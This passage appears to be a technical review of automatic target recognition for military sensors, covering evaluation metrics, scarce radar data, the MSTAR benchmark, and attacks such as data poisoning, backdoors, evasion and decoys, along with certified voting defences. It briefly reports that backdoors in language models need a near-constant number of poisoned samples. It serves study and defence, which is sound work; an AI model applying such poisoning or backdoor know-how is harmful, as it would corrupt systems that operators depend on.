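# Automated Target Recognition Under Scarce Data and Deliberate Deception

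## How target classifiers are built and how they are misled

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or civilian car. The data may come from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or a radar. Much of the published research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from many echoes collected along a flight path and works day or night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates the field from 1978, when Seasat-A, the first satellite with such a radar, was launched.

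Early programs relied on physical models of how radar waves scatter, and later ones on features that engineers designed by hand. Since the 2010s, neural networks have mostly replaced both. A network learns its classes from a training library, a collection of labelled images, and it can make serious errors when the sensor later produces images unlike those in the library. Military users face this problem because they have few images of an opponent's vehicles and the opponent can interfere with the images they do get.

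### One image through the system

When a drone photographs a tank partly hidden by branches, the sensor limits the detail available to every later step of recognition. In a radar image with a resolution of 0.3 metres, a hull seven metres long spans about 23 resolution cells, and the branches obscure some of them. Software may reduce the detail further. Shrinking a frame 1,920 pixels wide to fit a detector that accepts images of 640 by 640 pixels reduces a vehicle's length from 60 pixels to 20.

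Next the system has to find the tank, which radar work has traditionally treated as a separate job from naming it. Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed the classical three-stage chain in 1993. A pre-screener scans the whole scene and discards ground that plainly holds no target. A discriminator then rejects the remaining patches where natural clutter caused the alarm, and a classifier names the vehicle type in those that are left. The survey *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) explains that the amount of data falls from stage to stage while the computation grows, so the most intensive analysis runs only on a few patches. However, losses compound across the stages. If the first two stages keep 90% of the tanks and the classifier names 95% of those correctly, the system correctly names 85.5% of all the tanks, and a better classifier cannot recover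 the 10% lost earlier.

Detectors for camera images usually find and name objects in one network. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family that began in 2016, predicts boxes around objects and class probabilities from the full image in one pass. DETR, a rival family, uses the transformer architecture and outputs the whole set of objects directly. An adversary can still target either the finding or the naming. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a poisoning study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists the possible results: a wrong name, a box in the wrong place, far too many boxes, or no box at all.

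Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold below which the system drops it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more tanks but also raises more false alarms. Training does not guarantee that a box scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. A classifier with ten classes will also assign a vehicle of an eleventh type to one of those ten, sometimes with a high score, unless the designers added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

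A person then reviews the result in some systems, such as Project Maven, the US military's programme for running this kind of software on drone footage. How much that person has to decide depends on the classes the software uses. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) merge tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle", and acknowledge that an operator would have to judge the threat. A reviewer can reject a false alarm, but a tank that scores below the threshold won't come up for review unless someone is also watching the raw footage.

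### Scoring the output

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the true classes of objects with the classes a model assigned to them. For a hypothetical test with 100 tanks, 200 trucks and 700 civilian cars, 1,000 objects in total, the rows give the true class and the columns give the class the model assigned.

| True class | Named tank | Named truck | Named car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
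| Tank | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Truck | 20 | 160 | 20 | 200 |
| Car | 20 | 30 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 205 | 675 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all objects that the model classified correctly, which here is (80 + 160 + 650) / 1,000, or 89%. It depends heavily on the most common class. A program that labeled every object a car would reach 70% here without finding any tanks.

For the tanks alone, precision and recall matter more. Precision is the share of tank alarms that are right, 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real tanks that the model found, 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 73%. It is low whenever either precision or recall is very low. Radar engineers often quote a false alarm rate instead, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of objects that are not targets. Here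 that is 40 of 900, or 4.4%, even though one in three tank alarms is false.

Precision also depends on how common tanks are. If the same model, with the same error rates, is used in a district with 10 tanks instead of 100, it finds 8 of them and still raises 40 false tank alarms, so precision drops from 67% to 17%. Recall stays at 80% and accuracy rises slightly, to 90%. A test set with a high proportion of targets will therefore overstate the precision of a system meant for areas with mostly civilian traffic.

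These numbers all describe performance at one confidence threshold, while average precision covers the whole range of thresholds. The evaluator ranks the detections of one class by confidence, goes down the list, and records the precision each time a detection matches another real object. Say a scene holds three tanks, and the model's detections, in order of confidence, are a tank, a bush mistaken for a tank, and a second tank. The model misses the third tank. The precision is 1/1 at the first tank and 2/3 at the second, the missed tank counts as 0, and the average over the three tanks is 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

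Evaluating a detector also requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found the object. The usual measure is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover. The score mAP50 accepts a box if this ratio is at least 0.5, while the stricter mAP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Strict scoring can penalize harmless errors. In the detector comparison by Liezenga and colleagues, some models lost points because their box around a tank left out the gun barrel, but the researchers doubt that this matters to a user who mainly needs to know that a vehicle is there.

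Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that of the 120 tank alarms in the table, 70 have an average confidence of 0.95 and 60 of these are right (86%), while the other 50 have an average confidence of 0.60 and only 20 are right (40%). The model is overconfident in both groups, by about 9 and 20 percentage points, which average 14 points when weighted by the number of alarms. For a reviewer who sorts alarms by score, calibration may matter more than accuracy. The field rarely treats it as a standard metric. For example, the table of commonly used metrics in the survey by Zhou and colleagues includes accuracy, false alarm rate, F1 and mAP, but no measure of calibration.

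### From public photographs to a military detector

Almost all developers of military detectors start with a model that someone else has pretrained on public images. One common source is MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday pictures with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes. A network trained on these pictures learns to detect edges, textures and parts, and to draw boxes around objects. The developer then fine-tunes the model by replacing the old list of classes with the new one and continuing training on a small military set, in small steps that adjust the existing weights without erasing them.

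In a TNO experiment reported in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a publicly pretrained detector to distinguish 15 military vehicles, including the Leopard and Abrams tanks. With 8 real photographs per class, 120 in all, it reached an mAP50 of 62.9 on 449 test photographs. With 24 per class, it reached 83.1, which is high for a few hundred photographs. However, the photographs came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, so the vehicles are easy to find and hard only to identify. The gap of only a few points between mAP50 and mAP50:95 also suggests that finding them was easy.

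Detectors score lower without military fine-tuning and on harder footage. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public detectors on STORE, a non-public European set of 3,316 frames from 80 videos shot in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees obstructing the view. The models only had to distinguish people from vehicles, a far coarser task than telling 15 vehicle types apart, and the best reached an mAP50 of 29.3. None scored above 10 on the stricter measure for small objects seen from the air.

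The same team also tried fine-tuning on VisDrone, a public set of drone images of Chinese cities. The best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial views and fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground views. All the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from those of place and climate. Still, the result is plausible, because drone images resemble the aerial test footage more than the ground footage. The researchers conclude that training on military images remains crucial.

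Many radar classifiers also start from networks pretrained on photographs, because there are few large labelled radar datasets. But a radar image records how a surface scatters microwaves, and Zhou and colleagues warn that features learned from photographs may miss much of what distinguishes one radar target from another.

### Why the images are scarce

Images of military targets are scarce partly because of secrecy. Armed forces restrict access to operational imagery, and even STORE, a dataset for testing recognition software, is open only to the project's partners. The equipment is also rare. Researchers cannot photograph an opponent's newest howitzer on demand, and the pictures that circulate tend to repeat a few flattering views. Collecting images across a full range of distances, angles and surroundings is expensive, especially with radar, and labelling radar images takes an expert.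 Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, needed nearly two years to build a public radar library of 40 vehicle types, even though these were civilian vehicles that the team could park where it liked.

The target's own appearance also changes. A crew may turn the turret, open a hatch, strap on fuel drums or hang a camouflage net. Radar images are especially sensitive to such changes and to viewing angle. A small change in the direction from which the radar illuminates a vehicle can alter which parts return the strongest echoes, so two images of the same tank may differ more than images of two different tanks.

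"Too little data" can thus mean quite different problems. One is having only a handful of labelled images per class, in which case more images of the same kind would help. Training or adapting a classifier with so few images is called few-shot learning, and the 8 photographs in Fokkinga's experiment are a typical case.

The library may hold thousands of images of a tank but none in winter, none from a steep viewing angle and none of the later variant with extra armour. Similarly, a thousand frames of one parked vehicle from a single video cover very few conditions. When the system is used in conditions missing from the library, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Adding another thousand frames of the same parked vehicle would do little to reduce that difference.

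Finally, the image of the object may be poor even if the library is good. The tank under the branches may cover only 20 pixels, or a building may block half of it. In radar, speckle adds grain to the whole image, and the echo of a nearby tree can overlap the vehicle's. The image then lacks some of the information that distinguishes a tank from a truck. A second look from another angle might supply it, but more training can at best teach the model to use the remaining information well or to report low confidence.

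### MSTAR, the common yardstick

Because libraries are scarce, one has dominated radar research for three decades. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the 1990s. It contains 14,557 airborne radar images, at a resolution of 0.3 metres, showing ten military vehicles from all sides. The vehicles include the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. More than half of the studies on radar target recognition still use MSTAR, by Liu and colleagues' count.

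The standard protocol trains a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tests it on images of the same ten target types taken at 15°. The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points down at the target. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used 3,671 images for training and 3,203 for testing, and a modern network reached 99.1% accuracy, with about 29 errors. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point over a rival method would amount to about three images.

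The test is easy because the angle changes by only two degrees and none of the vehicles is deliberately concealed. Each vehicle stands on grass in the centre of its own small picture, so it does not have to be found first, and the test covers only the last stage of the chain. Most of the public images also come from a single location. The network in Shaya's study still scored 73% with the vehicle blanked out, by using a background shortcut in which the terrain around an object reveals its class.

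MSTAR also includes harder tests, in which the angle or the vehicle's configuration changes more. Researchers have devised more than 50 experimental set-ups from the same images, so results are hard to compare unless two papers use the same one. A score near 99% on the standard protocol is best read as a basic check that a method works.

### Where deception enters

An adversary can corrupt a model's training data, alter the inputs to a trained model, or deploy decoys. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker must control. The second criterion matters most for judging how realistic a threat is.

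Data poisoning means corrupting part of the training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. In a dirty-label attack, the adversary can assign false labels as well as change the images. A clean-label attack changes only the images and leaves the labels correct, which requires less access but is harder to do. Even if a military secures its own target library, developers who lack data turn to public datasets and public pretrained models, and Liezenga and colleagues, in their poisoning study, regard this reliance as the main vulnerability. Adversaries may also be able to poison data physically. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a DARPA briefing, Bastian (2025) identifies eight points where an adversary could enter a battlefield system. One is the environment, which the adversary can arrange so that the other side's sensors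 collect poisoned data.

Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. A backdoor attack is harder to carry out than other poisoning because the attacker must reach the training data and later place the trigger in front of the sensor. It is also harder to notice, since ordinary testing would catch a model that failed on every tank but might miss one that fails only on tanks with a certain marking. The amount of data an attacker must corrupt is a practical obstacle, and the attack in the TNO poisoning study needed a substantial portion of the training set.

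In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and working properly, and the adversary changes an object or its image at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. Many laboratory attacks alter the pixels directly, often too slightly for a person to notice. In the field, this would require access to the sensor's data feed, which Liezenga and colleagues consider improbable given the cyber defences around military systems. Adversaries can paint, cover or mark their own vehicles without such access. However, these physical changes must remain effective despite variations in distance, weather and movement, which do not affect attacks on stored pixels.

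How well the alteration works depends on what its designer knows about the model. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Gray-box tests lie in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a way to find the worst case, and call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary customers. The second argument fits a commercial service better than a missile seeker or a drone, which offers an opponent no such interface. An adversary without a captured system would probably have to practise on a substitute model and hope that the alteration also fools the real one.

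A decoy is a false object made to be classified as a real target. It requires the least access of any attack, since the deceiver only has to place it within the sensor's view and know something about what the sensor responds to, whether shape, heat or radar echo. A decoy that passes for a tank lowers the classifier's precision for tanks, whereas a real tank that evades recognition lowers recall. A good decoy may also fool the human reviewer, in which case the error can hardly be blamed on the classifier alone.

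For most of these attacks, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended. If an adversary alters all 100 tanks in the table to pass for cars, and the model then labels 45 of them "car", the attack success rate is 45%. But the model already labeled five of those tanks "car" before the alteration, so the alteration accounts for at most 40 percentage points. If the model labels another 20 altered tanks "truck", the rate excludes them, even though the defender has failed to recognize those tanks too. For a backdoor, the rate means little without the model's accuracy on images that lack the trigger, because testers are likely to find a backdoor that degrades ordinary performance.

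## What theory says about small datasets and corrupted data

Scarce data and deliberate deception make each other worse. An adversary who corrupts one of eight photographs of a tank has corrupted 12.5% of the classifier's training data for that tank, while one corrupted photograph among 800 is 0.125%. A small dataset also gives the classifier only a rough estimate of what distinguishes the classes, and an adversary can exploit the errors in that estimate. A developer with few images has few to spare for testing and may not notice the damage.

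Mathematical results quantify some effects of small datasets and corrupted data. They can hold for every possible learning algorithm or every attack of a given size, which no experiment can establish, but most assume data far simpler than real images. They are more useful for showing how data requirements grow or shrink than for predicting how many images a particular system needs.

### Resisting small changes takes more examples

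In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem with two classes of d-pixel images. The average image of one class is the negative of the other's. Each example is the average image of its class plus independent Gaussian noise at every pixel. The learner has to estimate the averages from labelled examples.

The average images have a typical magnitude of 1 per pixel, while the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels. For a 128 by 128 image, d is 16,384 and d^(1/4) is about 11, so the noise at a pixel can be several times larger than the signal. It is therefore almost impossible to tell the class from one pixel, but much easier from all 16,384 together, because the noise mostly cancels and the signal adds up. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single labelled example is enough for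 an error rate of at most 1%. The classifier uses that example as a template, multiplies a new image by it pixel by pixel, and picks the class from the sign of the sum.

Suppose an adversary can change every pixel of the new image by at most a small amount ε. Unlike random noise, these changes do not cancel, because the adversary can choose the most harmful direction at each pixel. The template made from one example is mostly noise, and the adversary can exploit that noise at thousands of pixels at once.

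The defence is to average more examples into the template. With n examples, the noise in the template falls to about d^(1/4)/√n per pixel. The adversary's changes then shift the sum by roughly ε × d^(1/4)/√n per pixel, against a true signal of about 1. Keeping the shift below the signal requires n to grow in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm will perform near chance, misclassifying close to half of the altered images on average.

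For the 128 by 128 image, √d is 128. An ordinary classifier needs one example, and a robust one needs roughly a constant times 128ε². The logarithm leaves a gap of about a factor of ten between the number of examples proven necessary and the number proven sufficient. For a 256 by 256 image, √d doubles to 256, while the ordinary classifier still needs one example. This result describes scaling, so it doesn't mean that a real network needs 128 images per vehicle, or that 128 would be enough.

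The lower bound also applies to some distribution shifts, because the adversary in the proof only needs to make the same change to every image in a class. The bound therefore still holds if nobody alters individual images but the average image of each class has moved since training by up to ε per pixel in the worst possible direction. Snow or a new coat of paint would rarely move the images in exactly that direction, so natural shifts should usually be milder.

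How many more training examples robustness requires depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed images whose pixels are all either +1 or −1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of these values removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. In their experiments, rounding worked on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Thermal and radar images have many shades of grey, so they probably resemble CIFAR-10 more than MNIST.

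On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist altered images classified the altered training images almost perfectly, but got only 47% of the altered test images right. It did much better on unaltered test images, so the shortage of data mainly hurt robustness. Still, the Gaussian bound need not apply to real photographs, where the noise may be smaller. A learner may also start with useful knowledge about what the classes look like, which the Gaussian model rules out.

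*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) discusses a weaker goal than resisting every possible change, which is to resist all but a small share of them. It gives cases where this takes no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas resisting every change can be impossible with any number of examples. The weaker goal suits dust, haze and other changes that nobody chooses, but it is less reassuring against an opponent who searches for the exceptions.

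Another approach is to learn robustness in advance from other tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained once on many artificial tasks with worst-case changes. It can then adapt to a new task from clean examples alone and approach the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack. The same transformer with ordinary pretraining cannot approach that error, even with unlimited data.

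This is encouraging for anyone who has to add a rare vehicle to an existing system. However, the new tasks in the proof come from the same Gaussian family as the old ones, and a howitzer in a radar image may have little in common with what the model learned before. Kumano also finds that, even within that family, robust prediction takes more examples than ordinary prediction.

### How many poisoned images a library can tolerate

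The results so far concern changes to the input of a trained model. For corrupted training data, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the best possible learner needs n clean training examples to classify a given image reliably, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With more, an adversary would be able to reduce any learner's accuracy on that image to the level of guessing.

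Suppose n is 100, so the tolerable share of poisoned images is on the order of 1%. That is about 20 images in a library of 2,000 but only about 2 in a library of 200, and sneaking in 2 images is much easier than sneaking in 20. These estimates omit a constant factor that could raise or lower both numbers.

The reasoning is that a learner needs a clean sample of about n examples to understand the task. If one image in every n is poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned image on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of that size.

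The lethal dose varies by image because n does. Recognizing a tank in an open field may take few training examples, while recognizing one under branches may take many, so the same library could tolerate a fair amount of poisoned data for the first and almost none for the second. A system's average accuracy would not show this difference.

Wang and colleagues prove the relation in three artificial settings:

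- In the easiest, the learner already knows which images belong together and only has to find out which of k names goes with which group. It needs on the order of k examples, and corrupting a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- At the other extreme, m possible inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorize each label. Here the two quantities are m and 1/m.
- The last setting has k classes of Gaussian data, with the same spread in every direction. The proof gives only a minimum for n, so it confirms the full relation only if some learner comes close to that minimum.

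They also argue more generally that if two possible worlds would produce nearly the same data, a learner needs many examples to tell them apart, and an adversary needs to change only a few to make one look like the other. This argument makes the conjecture plausible for other kinds of data, including photographs and radar images, but doesn't prove it. No general proof or refutation seems to have appeared since.

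*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke et al., 2022) studies the lowest error a learner can guarantee when an adversary corrupts a given share of the data to make the learner fail on a chosen input. For linear classifiers and several other natural types of model, this error grows in proportion to the corrupted share, by a factor that depends on the complexity of the model type. More complex types generally need more examples, so this result also links poisoning to data scarcity.

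The conjecture assumes an adversary who knows what clean data looks like and can remove examples as well as insert them. An opponent who can only plant photographs on the web cannot delete anything from a military library, so a defender might do somewhat better in practice than N/n implies.

Since the limit is N/n, a defender who cannot collect more images can still try to reduce n. Wang and colleagues did this with data augmentation, adding modified copies of the training images, for example with shifted colours. On CIFAR-10, their models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and could provably tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images without losing accuracy. On a set of German traffic signs, the number of poisoned images they could tolerate more than tripled.

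A large library does not protect a system that has no defence. In experiments on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the success of a backdoor depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned samples, and that diluting them with more clean data helped little. This does not contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and these models used ordinary training. A defender can use more clean data to outweigh the poisoned samples, but only with a training method that takes advantage of it.

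*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) starts from the fact that poisoning installs a backdoor through learning, so the rule for recognizing the trigger must be learnable from examples. A defender with as many labelled samples as the attacker used could therefore rerun the attacker's procedure, but one with only a handful may not be able to.

### Certifying a result by majority vote

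*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that comes with a guarantee. It splits the training set among many models and lets them vote.

1. Assign every training image to one of 50 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by 50 and use the remainder as the group number.
2. Train one model on each group, in a repeatable way, so that the same group always produces the same model.
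3. Show the new image to all 50 models and choose the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate how many votes would have to change before another class could win.

Adding or removing a training image changes one group, so it affects at most one vote. Suppose 39 models vote "tank" and 11 vote "truck". In the worst case, each added image turns one tank vote into a truck vote, which narrows the gap of 28 by two. After 13 added images, the vote is still 26 to 24 for the tank, so no set of 13 images can change the result, however carefully the adversary designs them. A 14th could make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

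An altered image counts as two changes because the alteration may move it to another group and corrupt two models. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to resist only six altered images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. A pattern on the hull that fools a clean model is evasion, which the guarantee does not cover.

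The certificate also doesn't prove that the answer is right. If 39 models mistake a truck for a tank, it only guarantees that poisoning won't change the mistake. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after a given number of changes to the training data.

However, each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

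| Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None, as the vote gets under half right |

Adding voters could in principle make the vote more robust to poisoning, since k voters can tolerate at most about k/2 changes. On this dataset, however, adding voters weakened the individual models so much that the guarantee shrank. The best result covered only 9 changes among 50,000 images. On MNIST, where the digits are much easier to learn, the vote of 3,000 models trained on only 20 images each was still 93% accurate, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood more than 500 changes.

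Military libraries are far smaller. If a developer splits 2,000 images of ten vehicle types among 50 models, each model receives about 40 images, or four per type. With only 200 images in total, each model trains on four, which cover at most four of the ten types. The experiment by Fokkinga and colleagues used eight photographs per vehicle. Split among 50 models, those would reach at most eight, so at least 42 models would have no photograph of, say, a Leopard and would outvote the others whenever a real Leopard appeared.

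Using fewer groups strengthens the voters but weakens the guarantee. If each model needs 100 images, a library of 2,000 supports 20 voters, and even a unanimous vote resists at most 10 changes. A library of 200 supports two voters, which can resist one change at best, and only if the tie-breaking rule favours the right class. These limits are half the 20 and 2 that the lethal dose conjecture gave for the same libraries. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that, if the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A better voting scheme could then gain only a constant factor, so a defender with 200 images needs a learner that works with fewer examples.

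One way to get such a learner is to let all the voters share what they learn from unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi tried this for the case where the adversary can flip labels but cannot change the images. Even with 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, a single model reached 76% accuracy, up from 23%, and the vote on half of the test images withstood 392 flipped labels. A military developer could use this only if the images came from a trustworthy source, such as its own sensors, and only the labels were at risk.

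The standard calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one bad label is enough to switch a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how many flipped labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 groups certified up to 26.5% more flipped labels, in the median, than the standard calculation with 1,000 groups. Using 10 groups instead of 1,000 would help a small library a great deal. But the exact calculation applies to idealized networks of infinite width, and it covers only false labels, not doctored images.

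With very sparse data, even ten groups may be too many. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks that classify the members of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When an adversary could corrupt both labels and links, the method could typically use only about ten groups, and hardly any certified accuracy remained against a single poisoned label or link.

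Methods designed for few-shot learning do better by relying on a large pretrained model. *FCert* (2024) presents a method for certifying how many of the few labelled examples an adversary could poison without changing the model's prediction. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) builds on models that connect images with text. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of the CIFAR photographs, its method reached 96% certified accuracy with three poisoned examples and clearly beat partition voting.

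These numbers are impressive for such small training sets. However, they depend on a pretrained model that already represents the classes well, which radar developers may not have. The certificate also covers poison only in the few new examples, not in the pretrained model, which often comes from a public source.

A defence can work better than its certificate guarantees, since real attacks are seldom as efficient as the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of the data used to tune a small language model. Depending on the topic, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model at the lower of two randomness settings, and less than 2% of the time against a vote of 20 models. This result covers only one attack, whereas the certificate would hold against all attacks of a given size.

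### What a small test can prove

A developer without a certificate has to rely on testing, and small tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without an error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

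| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The test set of Fokkinga and colleagues has about 30 photographs per vehicle. A perfect score on one vehicle would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 10%. One error in n trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who found one error in 300 trials could claim only that the rate is below 1.6%.

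The trials must also be independent. Frames of the same parked truck are not independent, because whatever makes the classifier fail on one will probably make it fail on the rest. So a test set of 3,000 frames from a dozen videos may support a much weaker claim than the table suggests.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. A test on summer images gives little information about performance in winter, and an adversary looks for inputs that the test set lacks. A model with a backdoor can pass 3,000 trials if no tank in the test set carries the trigger, and the 3/n rule would then hold only for tanks without it.

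Schmidt and colleagues distinguish ordinary error, the probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn input, from robust error, the probability that some permitted change to that input would cause a misclassification. In their Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on one example can have an ordinary error of at most 1% and still fail on about half of the inputs once an adversary alters them. A larger test on unaltered inputs would not reveal this failure, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of the ordinary error.

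Testers can learn more by attacking the model themselves. If they alter 300 images and the classifier gets all of them right, the 3/n rule puts that attack's success rate below about 1% for similar images. An opponent with a better method could succeed more often.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a very accurate system can have very low precision when targets are rare. Suppose a detector finds 99% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects, in an area where one object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 objects. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are right, so the precision is about 9%, and a reviewer would have to reject about ten false alarms for every real target found.

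Detecting every target would raise the precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes around 3,000 independent images of non-targets with no false alarms. A test with no false alarms on 300 images would show only that the rate is below about 1%, so a detector could pass it and still produce ten false alarms for every real target in the field.

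A second look can help much more. Suppose the system examines every object twice and raises an alarm only if it identifies a target both times. If the errors in the two looks were independent, about 98 targets and 10 other objects would pass, and the precision would rise to 91%. But two frames taken a moment apart by the same camera share most of their errors, and a good decoy may fool the system both times. Using a different kind of sensor for the second look would make the errors more independent, since an object shaped like a tank may lack a tank's heat or radar echo.

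## Experiments with few training images and poor observations

With ten labelled radar images of each vehicle type, some recent classifiers correctly identify more than 90% of the vehicles in MSTAR. On harder datasets, the same number of images per class gives accuracies between 50% and 70%. Most of these experiments limit the training images and leave the test images clean. A smaller group leaves the training images unrestricted and degrades the test images by adding noise or hiding part of the vehicle.

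### Accuracy by number of images

Three recent studies measured accuracy on MSTAR with training sets of several sizes, and each used a different method to compensate for the lack of labels. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds knowledge of radar physics into the classifier. *General Feature Extraction in SAR Target Classification* (Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network on unlabelled images from a different radar. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Cr-GAN, which generates extra training images. For comparison, the last column shows ResNet-18, a standard network that Zhai's team trained without generated images.

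| Labelled images per class | Radar physics (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | Another radar (Muzeau and colleagues) | Generated images (Zhai and colleagues) | Plain ResNet-18 (Zhai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 74% | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 47.2% | 33.2% |
| 4 | – | – | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 80.7% | – | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 71.2% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 95.9% | – | – |
| 20 | 96.4% | – | – | – |
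| 100 | 99.8% | 99.1% | – | – |

The first few extra images help most. In the physics-based study, going from 5 to 10 images per class adds almost 12 percentage points to accuracy, while going from 20 to 100 adds about 3. At 100 images per class there is little left to gain, since the classifier makes only six errors on 2,425 test images.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report two average accuracies with 5 training images per class, 79.26% in their text and 80.70% in their table. The table's average weights every test image equally. Weighting every vehicle type equally gives 79.1%, so the text may use a different weighting. Accuracy varied widely between vehicle types. The classifier recognized 93% of the ZIL-131 trucks but only 60% of the BTR-70 armoured carriers.

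The same method did worse on aircraft and ships. For six types of airliner in satellite radar images, the reported accuracy was 63.53% with 10 images per class and 90.67% with 150. The 63.53% figure is uncertain because the accuracies for the six types average about 69%. For six classes of ship, accuracy was 69% with 10 images per class and 85% with 200. With 10 images, the classifier recognized no tankers or general cargo ships, and with 200 it still missed every general cargo ship. The two easiest classes make up half of the test images, which raises the overall accuracy. If each class counted equally, the accuracy with 10 images would be 50%.

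### Why the scores cannot be ranked

At 10 images per class, Muzeau's method scored 95.9% and the physics-based one 92.3%, but on different tests. Muzeau and colleagues used eight classes instead of the usual ten, leaving out the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, so their classifier could not confuse the T-72 with the similar T-62. One of the eight classes was a radar calibration object rather than a vehicle. It was easy to separate from the rest and made up about 30% of the test images.

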